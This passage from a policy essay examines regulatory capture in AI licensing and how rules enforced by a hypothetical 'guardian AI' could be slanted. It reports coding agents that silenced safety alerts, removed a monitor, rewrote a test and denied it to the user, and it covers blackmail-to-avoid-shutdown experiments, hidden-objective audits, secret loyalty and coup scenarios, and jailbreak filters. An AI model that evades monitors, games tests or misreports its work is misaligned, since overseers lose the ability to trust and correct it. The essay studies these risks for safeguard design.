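Developers sought licensing, but not consistently. Altman proposed it in 2023, but in 2025 he opposed requiring approval before release, and in 2026 he wanted an international certifier. Anthropic asked California to drop plans for a new agency in 2024, then proposed a national one with stronger powers two years later. Amodei says the position changed because newer models had made the dangers clear, whereas in 2023 and 2024 he thought nobody knew enough about the risks to write good binding rules.

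The changes also fit the companies' commercial positions, since a company with a lead has more reason to want barriers to competitors. OpenAI was the clear leader when Altman asked for licences, and had much closer competition when he turned against them. Anthropic was behind in 2024, but by August 2026 its annualized revenue was more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. But the models became more dangerous as Anthropic became more successful, and Washington's politics changed between Altman's two statements, so the timing is not enough to tell whether the companies acted on principle or self-interest.

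Licensing would probably help the companies by raising challengers' costs, limiting open models, giving them legal cover to coordinate and making decisions more predictable. It would also hurt them, because an agency could block their best products and every delay would lose them sales. Whether they would gain overall depends on details that nobody has settled, such as the licensing threshold and how the agency would treat open models.

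The third question is the hardest, because a rule can enrich its supporters and still benefit the public. Suppose a strict licence prevents $10 billion a year in expected harm but costs the public $3 billion in higher prices and lost innovation. The public gains $7 billion, even if much of the $3 billion goes to established developers. Now suppose an alternative licence, with subsidies for small firms, prevents $9.5 billion in harm and costs $0.5 billion, so the public gains $9 billion. A developer that lobbied for the first licence over the second would be moving policy away from the public interest, although both are better than no licence.

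Nobody can fill in these figures with confidence. Sacks and Amodei disagree about how dangerous the models are and how dangerous government control of them would be. The licensing debate has no independent judgement, like the National Research Council's on encryption, that both sides accept.

As of early December 2026, no American law requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. The Institute for Law & AI describes a federal safety bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan negotiated over several months, but Congress has not passed it. Democrats will control both houses from January, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto. Developers therefore have not achieved capture through licensing, whatever they intended.

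Developers may still have had influence. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cybersecurity abilities had led her to support the bill. Anthropic built that model and chose what to announce about it. Officials may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from accurate information while still depending for that information on a company with an interest in their response.

Sacks's claim about state laws does concern enacted rules. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. "Principally responsible" is still too strong, at least for California. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 with the backing of safety and public-interest groups before Anthropic supported any version, and SB 53 grew out of that effort. The three state laws also mainly require disclosure, which is a much lower barrier to entry than a licence.

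By the same four tests, the evidence of capture is stronger where developers wanted weaker rules. OpenAI asked the EU to remove specific wording, a change that stood to save it money, and the Parliament left the wording out. Developers fought SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it. There is no proof that lobbying was decisive in either case, and it is debatable whether the public lost. But both efforts ended in the result the companies wanted, unlike the campaign for licensing so far.

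### Support that is sincere and also pays

A company can attempt capture even if it fails to get a law passed, but it must have sought a rule that it knew or suspected would serve it at the public's expense. The evidence that Anthropic intended this is thin. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him Amodei had said that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself, but an anonymous second-hand account is poor evidence either way.

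A third possibility is that a company sincerely supports a rule that is also profitable. Amodei's proposals so far fit this description fairly well. Some of his positions would be strange for someone interested only in protecting a market. He opposes a federal law that would free Anthropic from most stricter state rules, and he wants companies to remain open to lawsuits even when they comply. Anthropic has also begun to observe a 14-day version of the speed limit before any law requires it. Karpf replies that Amodei's worries have not been serious enough to delay Anthropic's plans to go public.

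Stronger evidence would come from a case in which Anthropic's principles clearly conflicted with its profits. For example, it might lose its lead and still support an agency that could block its attempts to catch up. Internal documents might show which versions of a rule its lobbyists preferred and why. Later licensing decisions would be less helpful than they seem, because even an honest regulator approves familiar firms sooner in Carpenter's 2004 model.

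Whether developers' support is sincere or cynical would matter less for a guardian AI than it does in Washington. Amodei's outline needs a majority in Congress and probably the president's signature, so Sacks, Karpf and rival companies have time to attack it. A group of developers who built a guardian and wrote its first threat definition themselves would not need anyone else to adopt their proposal. Even if they honestly believed that their own safeguards were the right test of a safe project, writing that test into the definition would make the guardian stop every laboratory that worked differently.

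## Experiments on AI systems that enforce written rules

Anyone who builds a guardian AI will have to give it a definition of a threat. AI companies already do this on a smaller scale when they use models to enforce written rules about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. These models block answers and flag messages rather than police the physical world, but they show where people can alter a definition of danger once a machine applies it.

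| Where the definition sits | Who can change it | How fast | What record a change leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a written specification | The developer's training staff | After further training | A new specification, if the developer publishes it, and new training examples, which outsiders rarely see |
| A filter trained from lists of forbidden and allowed topics | The staff who write the lists or set the filter's sensitivity | Lists after retraining, sensitivity at once | Old and new lists, examples and settings, mostly inside the company |
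| A policy text that the model reads as it decides | Whoever operates the model | At once | Old versions of the text, if the operator keeps them, and the model's written reasoning |
| A list of approved users | Whoever runs the access programme | At once | An entry in the company's account records |

### A filter built from two lists

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Staff write a "constitution", here a set of plain-language rules that sorts topics into harmful and harmless. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes buying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model then writes sample questions and answers for each topic, and software translates and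 rewords them to add variety. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's question, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

The filter therefore has all three of a guardian's control points: a threat definition (the harmful list), a set of exemptions (the harmless list) and a threshold for the score. A prototype refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude's website. After Anthropic lengthened the harmless list, reset the thresholds and improved the training, a new filter for the same subject wrongly refused about 1.74 per cent.

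A version of the filter limited to chemical weapons blocked more than 95 per cent of a test set of jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). Without the filter, the model blocked 14 per cent. The filter raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, but refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. A guardian could similarly have a low overall error rate even if most of its errors affected one field or one rival laboratory.

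Staff decided how many harmless questions the filter could refuse, then set the thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible within that limit. This is a sensible way to run a product, but someone who read only the two lists would not learn how much risk the company had accepted to avoid annoying its customers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that judges each answer together with the question that prompted it. It flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic, compared with the earlier rate of 0.38 per cent. Attackers tried for more than 1,700 hours to break it, and none found a single method that made the guarded model answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded one.

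Both studies come from Anthropic, which paid outsiders to attack its own product. They are good evidence that a filter can enforce a list against users who want to evade it, but they did not test what happens if the people who write the list want to slant it. Sharma and colleagues see an advantage in a constitution that is easy to update, since new dangers will appear. But a filter that resists outside attack would enforce a slanted list just as firmly.

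The filter also learns much of what the constitution's terms cover from the sample questions. For example, "scaling up production of restricted chemicals" could include or exclude a university laboratory that doubles its output, depending on the samples used in training. Comparing two versions of the constitution would not reveal a change in those samples.

### A policy read at the moment of use

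OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that take a written policy and a piece of content from an operator and reason about whether the content breaks the policy. A traditional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator can rewrite the policy and apply the new version to the next message without retraining the model.

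OpenAI developed the method for its own use, in a tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI often launches a new model under stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. A guardian's listing body might need the same flexibility. But the body could also switch to a lenient policy for a few hours, approve an application from its friends, and then restore the strict policy. An outsider who read the policy only before and after the switch would see no change.

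The models were not very accurate when they had to apply several policies at once. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3 per cent, the smaller one 43.6 per cent and Safety Reasoner 52.2 per cent. But a model got credit only if it was right about every policy. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86 per cent of the time on each would score about 47 per cent. A guardian AI would presumably be much more accurate than these models.

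OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Developers who want a rule that anyone can read, rather than one implicit in training examples, may therefore have to accept a less accurate enforcer. Investigators can also check the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was asked to apply.

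### A list of approved users

An operator can leave the definition alone and change whom it applies to. Anthropic's access programme for Mythos 5.2 works this way. Adding a user requires no retraining or new wording, so it leaves the least evidence of the four kinds of change. Anthropic has also studied isolating knowledge that has both peaceful and dangerous uses in separate modules of a model, which an operator can switch on or off. A guardian's builders could use such a switch to give themselves abilities that they deny to others, without changing any published rule.

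### Whether models learn the purpose of a rule

A model that understood why a rule existed might resist a bad amendment, or at least apply a vague one sensibly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether teaching a model reasons makes its good behaviour carry over to new situations. They put Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown, sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests.

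Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Examples in which a human faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice worked as well with a twenty-eighth of the training text, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader set of alignment tests.

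The same study shows that a specification's effect depends heavily on work its readers never see. To make the advice examples, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. With the same constitution, the model misbehaved in 19 per cent of tests without the rewriting and in about 1 per cent with it.

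These results suggest that a guardian should learn why technologies are dangerous as well as which ones are on the list. They are only indirect evidence about amendments, because Kutasov and colleagues changed the situation and did not reword a rule to test whether the model kept to the rule's old purpose. However, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the story called the AI something other than Claude, even though the name has no bearing on whether blackmail is wrong.

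A more recent judgement from the same company is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was summarising experience, whereas Kutasov and colleagues report controlled experiments. But their experiments covered mainly older, smaller models and a few kinds of misconduct, and they say their methods may not keep working as models improve. Lindsey's warning probably deserves more weight for a guardian, because it would constantly meet cases that nobody had tested.

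### Agents that turned routine instructions into permission

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its own agents, without being asked, weakened the systems that monitor for misbehaviour. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) dates the incidents to 3 and 6 October, and *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the agents reached their decisions.

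A researcher told an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol not to post anything in Slack, a workplace chat service, while it collected employees' comments there. When the safety monitor stalled, the agent concluded that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The Sol agent then reversed this conclusion and ordered the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording what it found, but no human received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

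The other agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, was copying part of a software system. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it passed the job to an assistant, it softened the instruction to say that monitoring should be kept "as appropriate" to the code, and both it and the assistant took the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required monitoring to be absent. When the user asked, the Astra agent denied having removed the monitor.

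The Astra case was close to quiet redirection, though it happened by accident. A firm prohibition became a matter of judgement as agents passed it along, and the system then complied with its own revised test. A guardian would probably also divide its work among many agents, so it might end up enforcing an internal paraphrase of the threat definition that no human had approved.

OpenAI plans experiments to find out whether the agents failed to understand why monitoring matters or had some tendency to evade it. Better memory might prevent some failures, since OpenAI had earlier found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks and that training them to remember helped. Forgetting does not explain the Sol agent's mistake, because that agent remembered its instruction but stretched its meaning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names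 "motivated reasoning" as one of two alignment problems behind its own models' break-ins that summer.

Two cases are too few to show how common this is. OpenAI has seen several other cases in which an agent launched new software with monitoring turned off, but Zorz does not say how many launches went properly. OpenAI has since instructed the automated reviewer of its coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring.

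### Audits for hidden aims

A worse possibility is that a model has an aim it does not reveal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find such an aim. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring that developers use during training, then gave it to four teams who did not know its aim. Three teams, which could inspect the model's internal workings and training data, found the aim, while the fourth failed with only the ability to exchange messages with the model.

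This is encouraging, but four teams are a small sample, and they knew they were looking for something. The result also means that a guardian's builders could make an audit much weaker by restricting what the auditors may inspect, even for a respectable reason such as security.

Kutasov and colleagues later found that training a model on situations resembling a test lowered its rate of misconduct on that test without improving its results on separate audits. A developer could therefore make an audit unreliable, even unintentionally, by training on similar questions. They also acknowledge that Anthropic's audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action on its own. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so auditors learn less from reading what it writes.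 Anthropic's interpretability researchers are now developing ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

### Secret loyalty

The hidden aim that matters most for capture is loyalty to a person. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power. People who attempt a coup have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems that replaced them might not refuse. One danger they describe is a system that appears to serve its official purpose while secretly working for a small group. Such a system might pass its loyalty on to any successors it helped design.

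This argument is about future systems and includes no claim that a secretly loyal model has been found in use. It fits a guardian well, because a guardian would have more power than any army and no human staff who could refuse an order.

Secret loyalty differs from quiet redirection because a secretly loyal guardian breaks its published rules. Auditors could look for such breaches by showing the guardian 1,000 pairs of imaginary projects that are identical except for the owner's name. If it favours its builders in one pair in 50, the auditors should see about 20 unexplained differences, but if it does so in one pair in 10,000, they have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing any.

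The same audit would miss a bias in the definition itself, such as a counting rule that leaves out the builders' data generation. Both projects in a pair use the same methods, so a guardian that follows its rules exactly would treat them alike, and the auditors would find nothing however many pairs they tested.

### The obedience dilemma

Whoever controls the listing body can redirect a guardian that accepts every validly adopted definition. The guardian could be built to notice and refuse slanted amendments, but it would then be deciding which definitions to accept, which takes power from the people who were meant to oversee it.

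Present AI training tends to encourage obedience. In the study by Kutasov and colleagues, the instruction that produced the best examples of resisting temptation told the model to object openly to rules it found unjust but to leave the final decision to humans. The study also quotes a model trained on the advice examples. It faces shutdown because new leaders have changed its company's priorities, and it decides not to resist, reasoning "That's their right." This was clearly the better choice, since the alternative was blackmail. A guardian that reasoned this way would also decide not to resist new leaders who had lawfully captured the listing body.

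An obedient guardian also has to know whose instructions take priority. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to put instructions from the company running the model above those of the developer using it, and the developer's above those of ordinary users. In one test, a user's message tried to make the model say "access granted" against a higher-ranking instruction. The larger model resisted 72.8 per cent of the time and the smaller one 51.2 per cent, although OpenAI does not intend these models for conversation with users. A guardian would need to be far more reliable, and even one that ranked instructions perfectly would know only who had the authority to amend the definition, not whether they were using it honestly.

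Giving the guardian a veto creates a different problem, because it may also refuse legitimate amendments. Suppose the listing body adopts 200 amendments over the years, of which 10 are attempts at capture. The guardian refuses nine of those 10, but also refuses one in 10 of the 190 legitimate ones. Of the 28 amendments it refuses, 19 are legitimate changes, such as exemptions for harmless research. If the listing body can overrule these refusals, it can restore the 19 legitimate amendments, but a captured body can also force through the nine capture attempts. If it cannot overrule them, the guardian makes the final decision on changes to its own threat definition.

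A superintelligent guardian might make far fewer mistakes than this, but its understanding of what the definition is for would still come from its training. Its veto could therefore protect the original builders' view of danger against everyone who came later, including people trying to correct it. The Sol agent's reasoning about Slack also shows that a model can reach a sensible interpretation of a rule on its own and then reason its way to a worse one.

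The instruction to object but defer is a partial remedy. A guardian could enforce an amendment it thought unfair while publishing its reasons for disagreeing, which would warn outsiders much as the disagreement between NIH staff and their deputy director over tuberculosis research did. This would help only if somebody outside the listing body had the power to act on the warning. If the body controlled the guardian's training as well as its threat definition, it could also treat the objections as a fault and train the guardian to stop making them.

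## Safeguards for threat lists and exemptions, and the evidence for them

Governments have tried many ways to let outsiders check or challenge ordinary regulators. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, review the remedies in their book's case studies. They suspect that most American agencies suffer from weak capture or none, and conclude that existing defences must be doing some good. This is only indirect evidence for any particular defence, because well-protected agencies also differ from others in their staff, industries and public support.

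### Separate bodies for listing, licensing and building

One body could write the threat definition and another could grant exemptions, with the guardian's builders excluded from both. An applicant would then have to influence two sets of officials. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued in 1999 that separating regulators also divides their information, which leaves each regulator less room for private deals.

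In the earlier example, the exemption was worth $100 million and it cost the laboratory $2 to give officials $1 of benefit, so a reward of $50 million kept a single office honest. Suppose instead that two offices hold the same evidence, and whichever reports it first gets the whole reward. The laboratory then has to outbid the full reward at each office, so a reward of $25 million is enough.

The US Minerals Management Service leased offshore oil tracts, collected the revenue and enforced safety rules. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Interior Department abolished it and gave these jobs to three separate bodies. Christopher Carrigan, who studied the agency for Moss and Carpenter's book, found that industry influenced it, but that voters and legislators had also given it conflicting aims. Separating the jobs can reduce such conflicts even in an agency that nobody has captured.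 The department also tightened its drilling rules in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much the split improved safety.

Separation could backfire if officials' main problem is a lack of knowledge. According to the political scientist Nolan McCarty, even a well-meaning regulator may know too little to write good rules for a very complex industry. Dividing its experts between two bodies could leave both more dependent on industry. Separation can also exist only on paper, as it did when the NSA made many of the State Department's decisions about encryption.

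### Published reasons for every listing

Rules could require a listing body to publish each proposed change, accept comments and explain its decision. This makes it harder for one group to set the agenda unnoticed. The legal scholar Steven Croley argues that public notice helps watchdog groups and journalists more than it helps companies, which would follow an agency's work anyway. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* describes a demanding version in Peru, where the communications and energy regulators publish a table of the comments they receive and explain why they accepted or dismissed them.

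Officials' reasons matter more when a court can reject them. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983, partly because officials had not explained why they didn't require airbags alone. But courts act only after officials have made a decision, and only if someone with the right to sue does so. Congress had ruled out even this limited court review for the Munitions List.

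Officials may also leave the real reasons for a decision out of the published file. Fotak and colleagues found no significant political effects in the Commerce Department's open process for exclusions from the steel and aluminium tariffs. But in October 2019 the department's inspector general warned that officials had discussed requests off the record with interested parties and appeared to be running an unofficial appeals process. The warning did not establish that anyone had bought a decision, but it shows that an inspector with access to emails can find problems that a statistical study of outcomes would miss. Republican donors did do better in getting exclusions from the China tariffs, and in 2021 the GAO reported that the office in charge of those exclusions had not fully documented its internal procedures.

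Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency requirements would be enough to curb industry influence. One reason for doubt is that a duty to explain changes doesn't cover threats that nobody proposes to list. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz suggest that the White House office that reviews federal regulations should also review agencies' failures to act. Similarly, a guardian's listing body could be required to answer well-supported petitions by a deadline. Under such a rule, a 2011 petition to add the Novichok agents to the chemical schedules might have failed, but it would have produced a public explanation.

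Publication also works best when people are paying attention, and disasters often draw their attention. Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980, over the chemical industry's objections, after press reports about contamination at Love Canal in New York State. A successful guardian would prevent many such disasters, so there might be few readers for the explanations its listing body publishes.

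### A public register of exemptions that expire

A register could show who holds each exemption, for what purpose, on what grounds and until when. A holder whose exemption expires has to justify it again, whereas the holder of an exemption with no end date can keep it just by blocking changes to the rules, as the five nuclear powers have done under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Expiry can remove many exemptions. The US trade office granted more than 2,200 exclusions from the China tariffs, most of them for about a year. It extended 549, and in March 2022, after most of those had lapsed, it reinstated 352 of them. Officials did not renew every exclusion automatically, but we can't tell from these numbers whether they kept the right ones.

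An exemption can outlast its end date if the regulator is slow to review it. The European Union bans lead and several other hazardous substances in electronics but exempts particular uses for limited periods. If a manufacturer applies for renewal in time, the exemption stays valid until the European Commission decides, so applicants benefit when the Commission is overworked. Some exemptions for lead that were due to end in July 2021 were still in force four years later because the Commission had not finished its reviews.

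A guardian could avoid this problem by stopping exempt work on the expiry date unless it had received a new decision. Expiry would still do little to limit an exemption that its holder needed only once. If a laboratory had a six-month exemption to train the guardian's successor and finished in five months, the exemption would expire too late to prevent the training.

### No exemptions for builders and overseers

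A rule could bar the guardian's builders and listing body from receiving any exemption. This would address the most obvious conflict of interest without requiring anyone to prove improper influence in a particular case.

Governments have found it difficult to apply such a rule to themselves. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that states could not fine federal facilities for past violations of hazardous waste law. Congress changed the law that year to allow such fines, including against the government's weapons plants. But the president could still exempt a facility for a year at a time in the "paramount interest" of the United States. In 1995, after former workers sued over the burning of toxic waste at a secret air base near Groom Lake, Nevada, President Clinton exempted the base from disclosure requirements that would reveal classified information. Later presidents renewed the exemption year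 after year. The exemption was public, had an end date and required a new decision each time, but renewal became routine because the government was deciding whether to exempt itself.

The US Food and Drug Administration offers evidence about exemptions for overseers. Its drug advisers sometimes need waivers of conflict-of-interest rules because they have financial ties to drug companies. A 2007 law told the agency to reduce its rate of waivers in steps, to 75 per cent of the 2007 level by 2012, and to publish each waiver before the advisory meeting. The agency stayed below the limits, but Congress dropped them in 2012 after complaints that the limits made qualified advisers harder to find.

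A blanket ban on members with financial ties may also exclude people whose ties don't bias them. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study of votes by FDA advisers found that those with ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted for it about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for advisers without ties. She found no such bias in advisers who also had ties to its competitors. These are correlations, and the ties may not have caused the votes, since a company may hire experts who already like its drug. Still, they suggest a listing body should worry most about members whose only stake is in the guardian's builders.

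Banning exemptions for the builders could hinder repairs to the guardian. The builders may be the people best able to make those repairs, which might require work that the threat definition forbids. Another team could do that work under licence, but its members would then hold the most valuable exemption.

### Funded opponents in each proceeding

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that public-interest groups should take part in regulation as a third party. A group would see all the regulator's information, sit in on its negotiations with companies, and have the same power as the regulator to sue them. Ayres and Braithwaite expected companies to try to capture the group as well, so they wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

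The proposal addresses the imbalance that Olson described between a few large winners and many small losers. *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs*, by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz, finds the same imbalance in insurance. Public funding can correct this imbalance cheaply. In the earlier example, an exemption cost each of eight billion people 25 cents. A levy of a tenth of a cent per person would raise $8 million to pay lawyers and scientists to oppose the exemption.

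NAIC, the association of American state insurance commissioners, says its consumer programme began in 1992 and pays for 23 representatives to travel to its public meetings and take part. *The Possibility of Preventing Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) reports that Schwarcz sees considerable potential in several programmes of this kind and thinks the two most successful forms could work especially well together. Such programmes work better when the representatives share a clear purpose and have expertise and public legitimacy.

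Including outside representatives in meetings does not guarantee them influence. PropertyCasualty360 (2008) describes a complaint by Birny Birnbaum, a consumer representative at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), that the NAIC had invited no consumer organisation to a discussion of the future of state regulation. ThinkAdvisor's *Birny Birnbaum Gives Up NAIC Consumer Rep Role* (2024) reports that he left the role after 25 years because he no longer felt his work there was doing much good.

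Advocates with a formal role in individual cases probably have more effect. Most American states have an office that represents customers when utilities seek to change their prices. The economist Stephen Littlechild found that settlements negotiated with Florida's office produced most of the savings from the state's utility rate reviews between 1976 and 2002. Customers might have received some of these savings without the office, but utilities had a reason to bargain with it because it could oppose them before the regulator. An opponent in a guardian's licensing cases would likewise need access to the evidence and a right of appeal, as well as permission to speak.

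### Independent staff and cooling-off periods

A listing body with its own scientists can check what companies tell it, which reduces information capture. In Moss and Carpenter's book, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compares three American public health agencies with the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, which has been much less independent of gun dealers. The health agencies had developed their own scientific expertise, and Cuéllar thinks this increased their legitimacy and autonomy. The health agencies also had wider public support, so expertise may explain only part of the difference.

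Von Knebel cites Boeing as an example of the opposite approach. Boeing won the right to certify much of its own work, which contributed to critical safety problems in the 737 MAX going undetected before two of the aircraft crashed. AI regulators might drift towards a similar arrangement because private companies pay specialists far more than governments do.

Cooling-off periods make officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. They are meant to weaken the incentive that probably made departing patent examiners generous to future employers. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later joined industry became more supportive of it in their last year in office. But a long wait may deter good candidates, and a short one may not matter to someone expecting a very well-paid job. Government ethics offices also have to recognise the conflict, and one academic told Wei and colleagues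 that these offices often lack knowledge of the AI industry and the variety of jobs in it.

### Auditors and evaluators inside AI companies

The best experimental evidence for any of these safeguards comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the auditors' measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment tested the changes as a package, so we can't tell which one mattered most. Danger scores are also harder to check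 than chimney emissions, so the same changes may work less well for a guardian AI.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend similar protections for audits of AI companies. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditing and industry in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine, and for a body with government-approved standards to oversee the auditors. They recommend that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold.

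Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches best practice in early 2026. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

An embedded evaluator works inside a company instead of testing only the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators with wide access to a guardian could look for the private guidance and training examples that determine what a vague threat definition covers in practice.

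By December 2026, two leading developers had started such programmes:

- Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people and notes that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.
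- OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), limit what the public can learn. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers will at least know where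 the gaps are.

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agreed. The assessments also concentrate on models' alignment and safeguards, so they would not normally reveal whether a company was exempting its friends from its access rules.

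Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is socially too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Such ties are a known route to cultural capture, though they don't prove bias, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report.

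Evaluators who work inside a company can be captured quickly, as bank supervision shows. American supervisors have long stationed examiners in large banks, a precedent that Amodei cited when he proposed embedded evaluators. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. One employee told Beim's team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though each new team would need time to learn how its company worked.

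As of December 2026, no American law required embedded evaluators. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal AI legislation as largely stalled. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that President Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. A guardian's evaluators would therefore need secure funding, the power to delay an amendment, and protection from dismissal by the builders.

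### Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log would make it hard to hide even a rule change that lasted only a few hours. Each entry contains a rule change and a "hash" of the previous entry, a short code calculated from its text. Changing even one word changes the hash. Suppose entry 41 introduces a lenient rule and entry 42 restores the strict one. If the body later deletes entry 41, the hash in entry 42 no longer matches the entry before it. Correcting that hash changes every later one, so anyone who saved a recent hash can detect the deletion.

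Web browsers use a similar system to monitor the companies that issue certificates confirming websites' identities. In 2015 Google found in public logs that Symantec staff had issued certificates for Google's own domain without permission. Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates, and its browser later stopped trusting the company's certificates. The logs had an effect because Google could punish Symantec.

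In May 2025, the AI company xAI promised to publish the instructions for its chatbot Grok on GitHub, a site that records successive versions of files. Grok had made unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the instructions. Readers can compare the published versions, but they cannot confirm that Grok is running the same text.

A guardian could close that gap by ignoring any instruction that is not in the log. Keeping copies of the log in several countries would make it harder to show different versions to different people. Changes made through retraining would still be hard to interpret, because a hash of the new training data proves that something changed but doesn't show what the change means.

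### Threat lists that are too dangerous to publish

Some threat definitions, such as a list of mutations that make a virus spread more easily, would teach people how to create the threat. SecureDNA, a non-profit, uses encryption to screen orders for synthetic DNA against a hazard list without revealing the list to its users. A guardian could enforce a secret list as easily as a public one, but outsiders would have trouble checking whether someone had slanted it.

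Much of the definition could be public. Publishing the limit of 10^27 operations and the rule for counting them would not show anyone how to build a dangerous model, and naming an exemption's holder would rarely help anyone make a weapon. A listing body should therefore have to justify secrecy for each item it withholds and publish the number of secret items.

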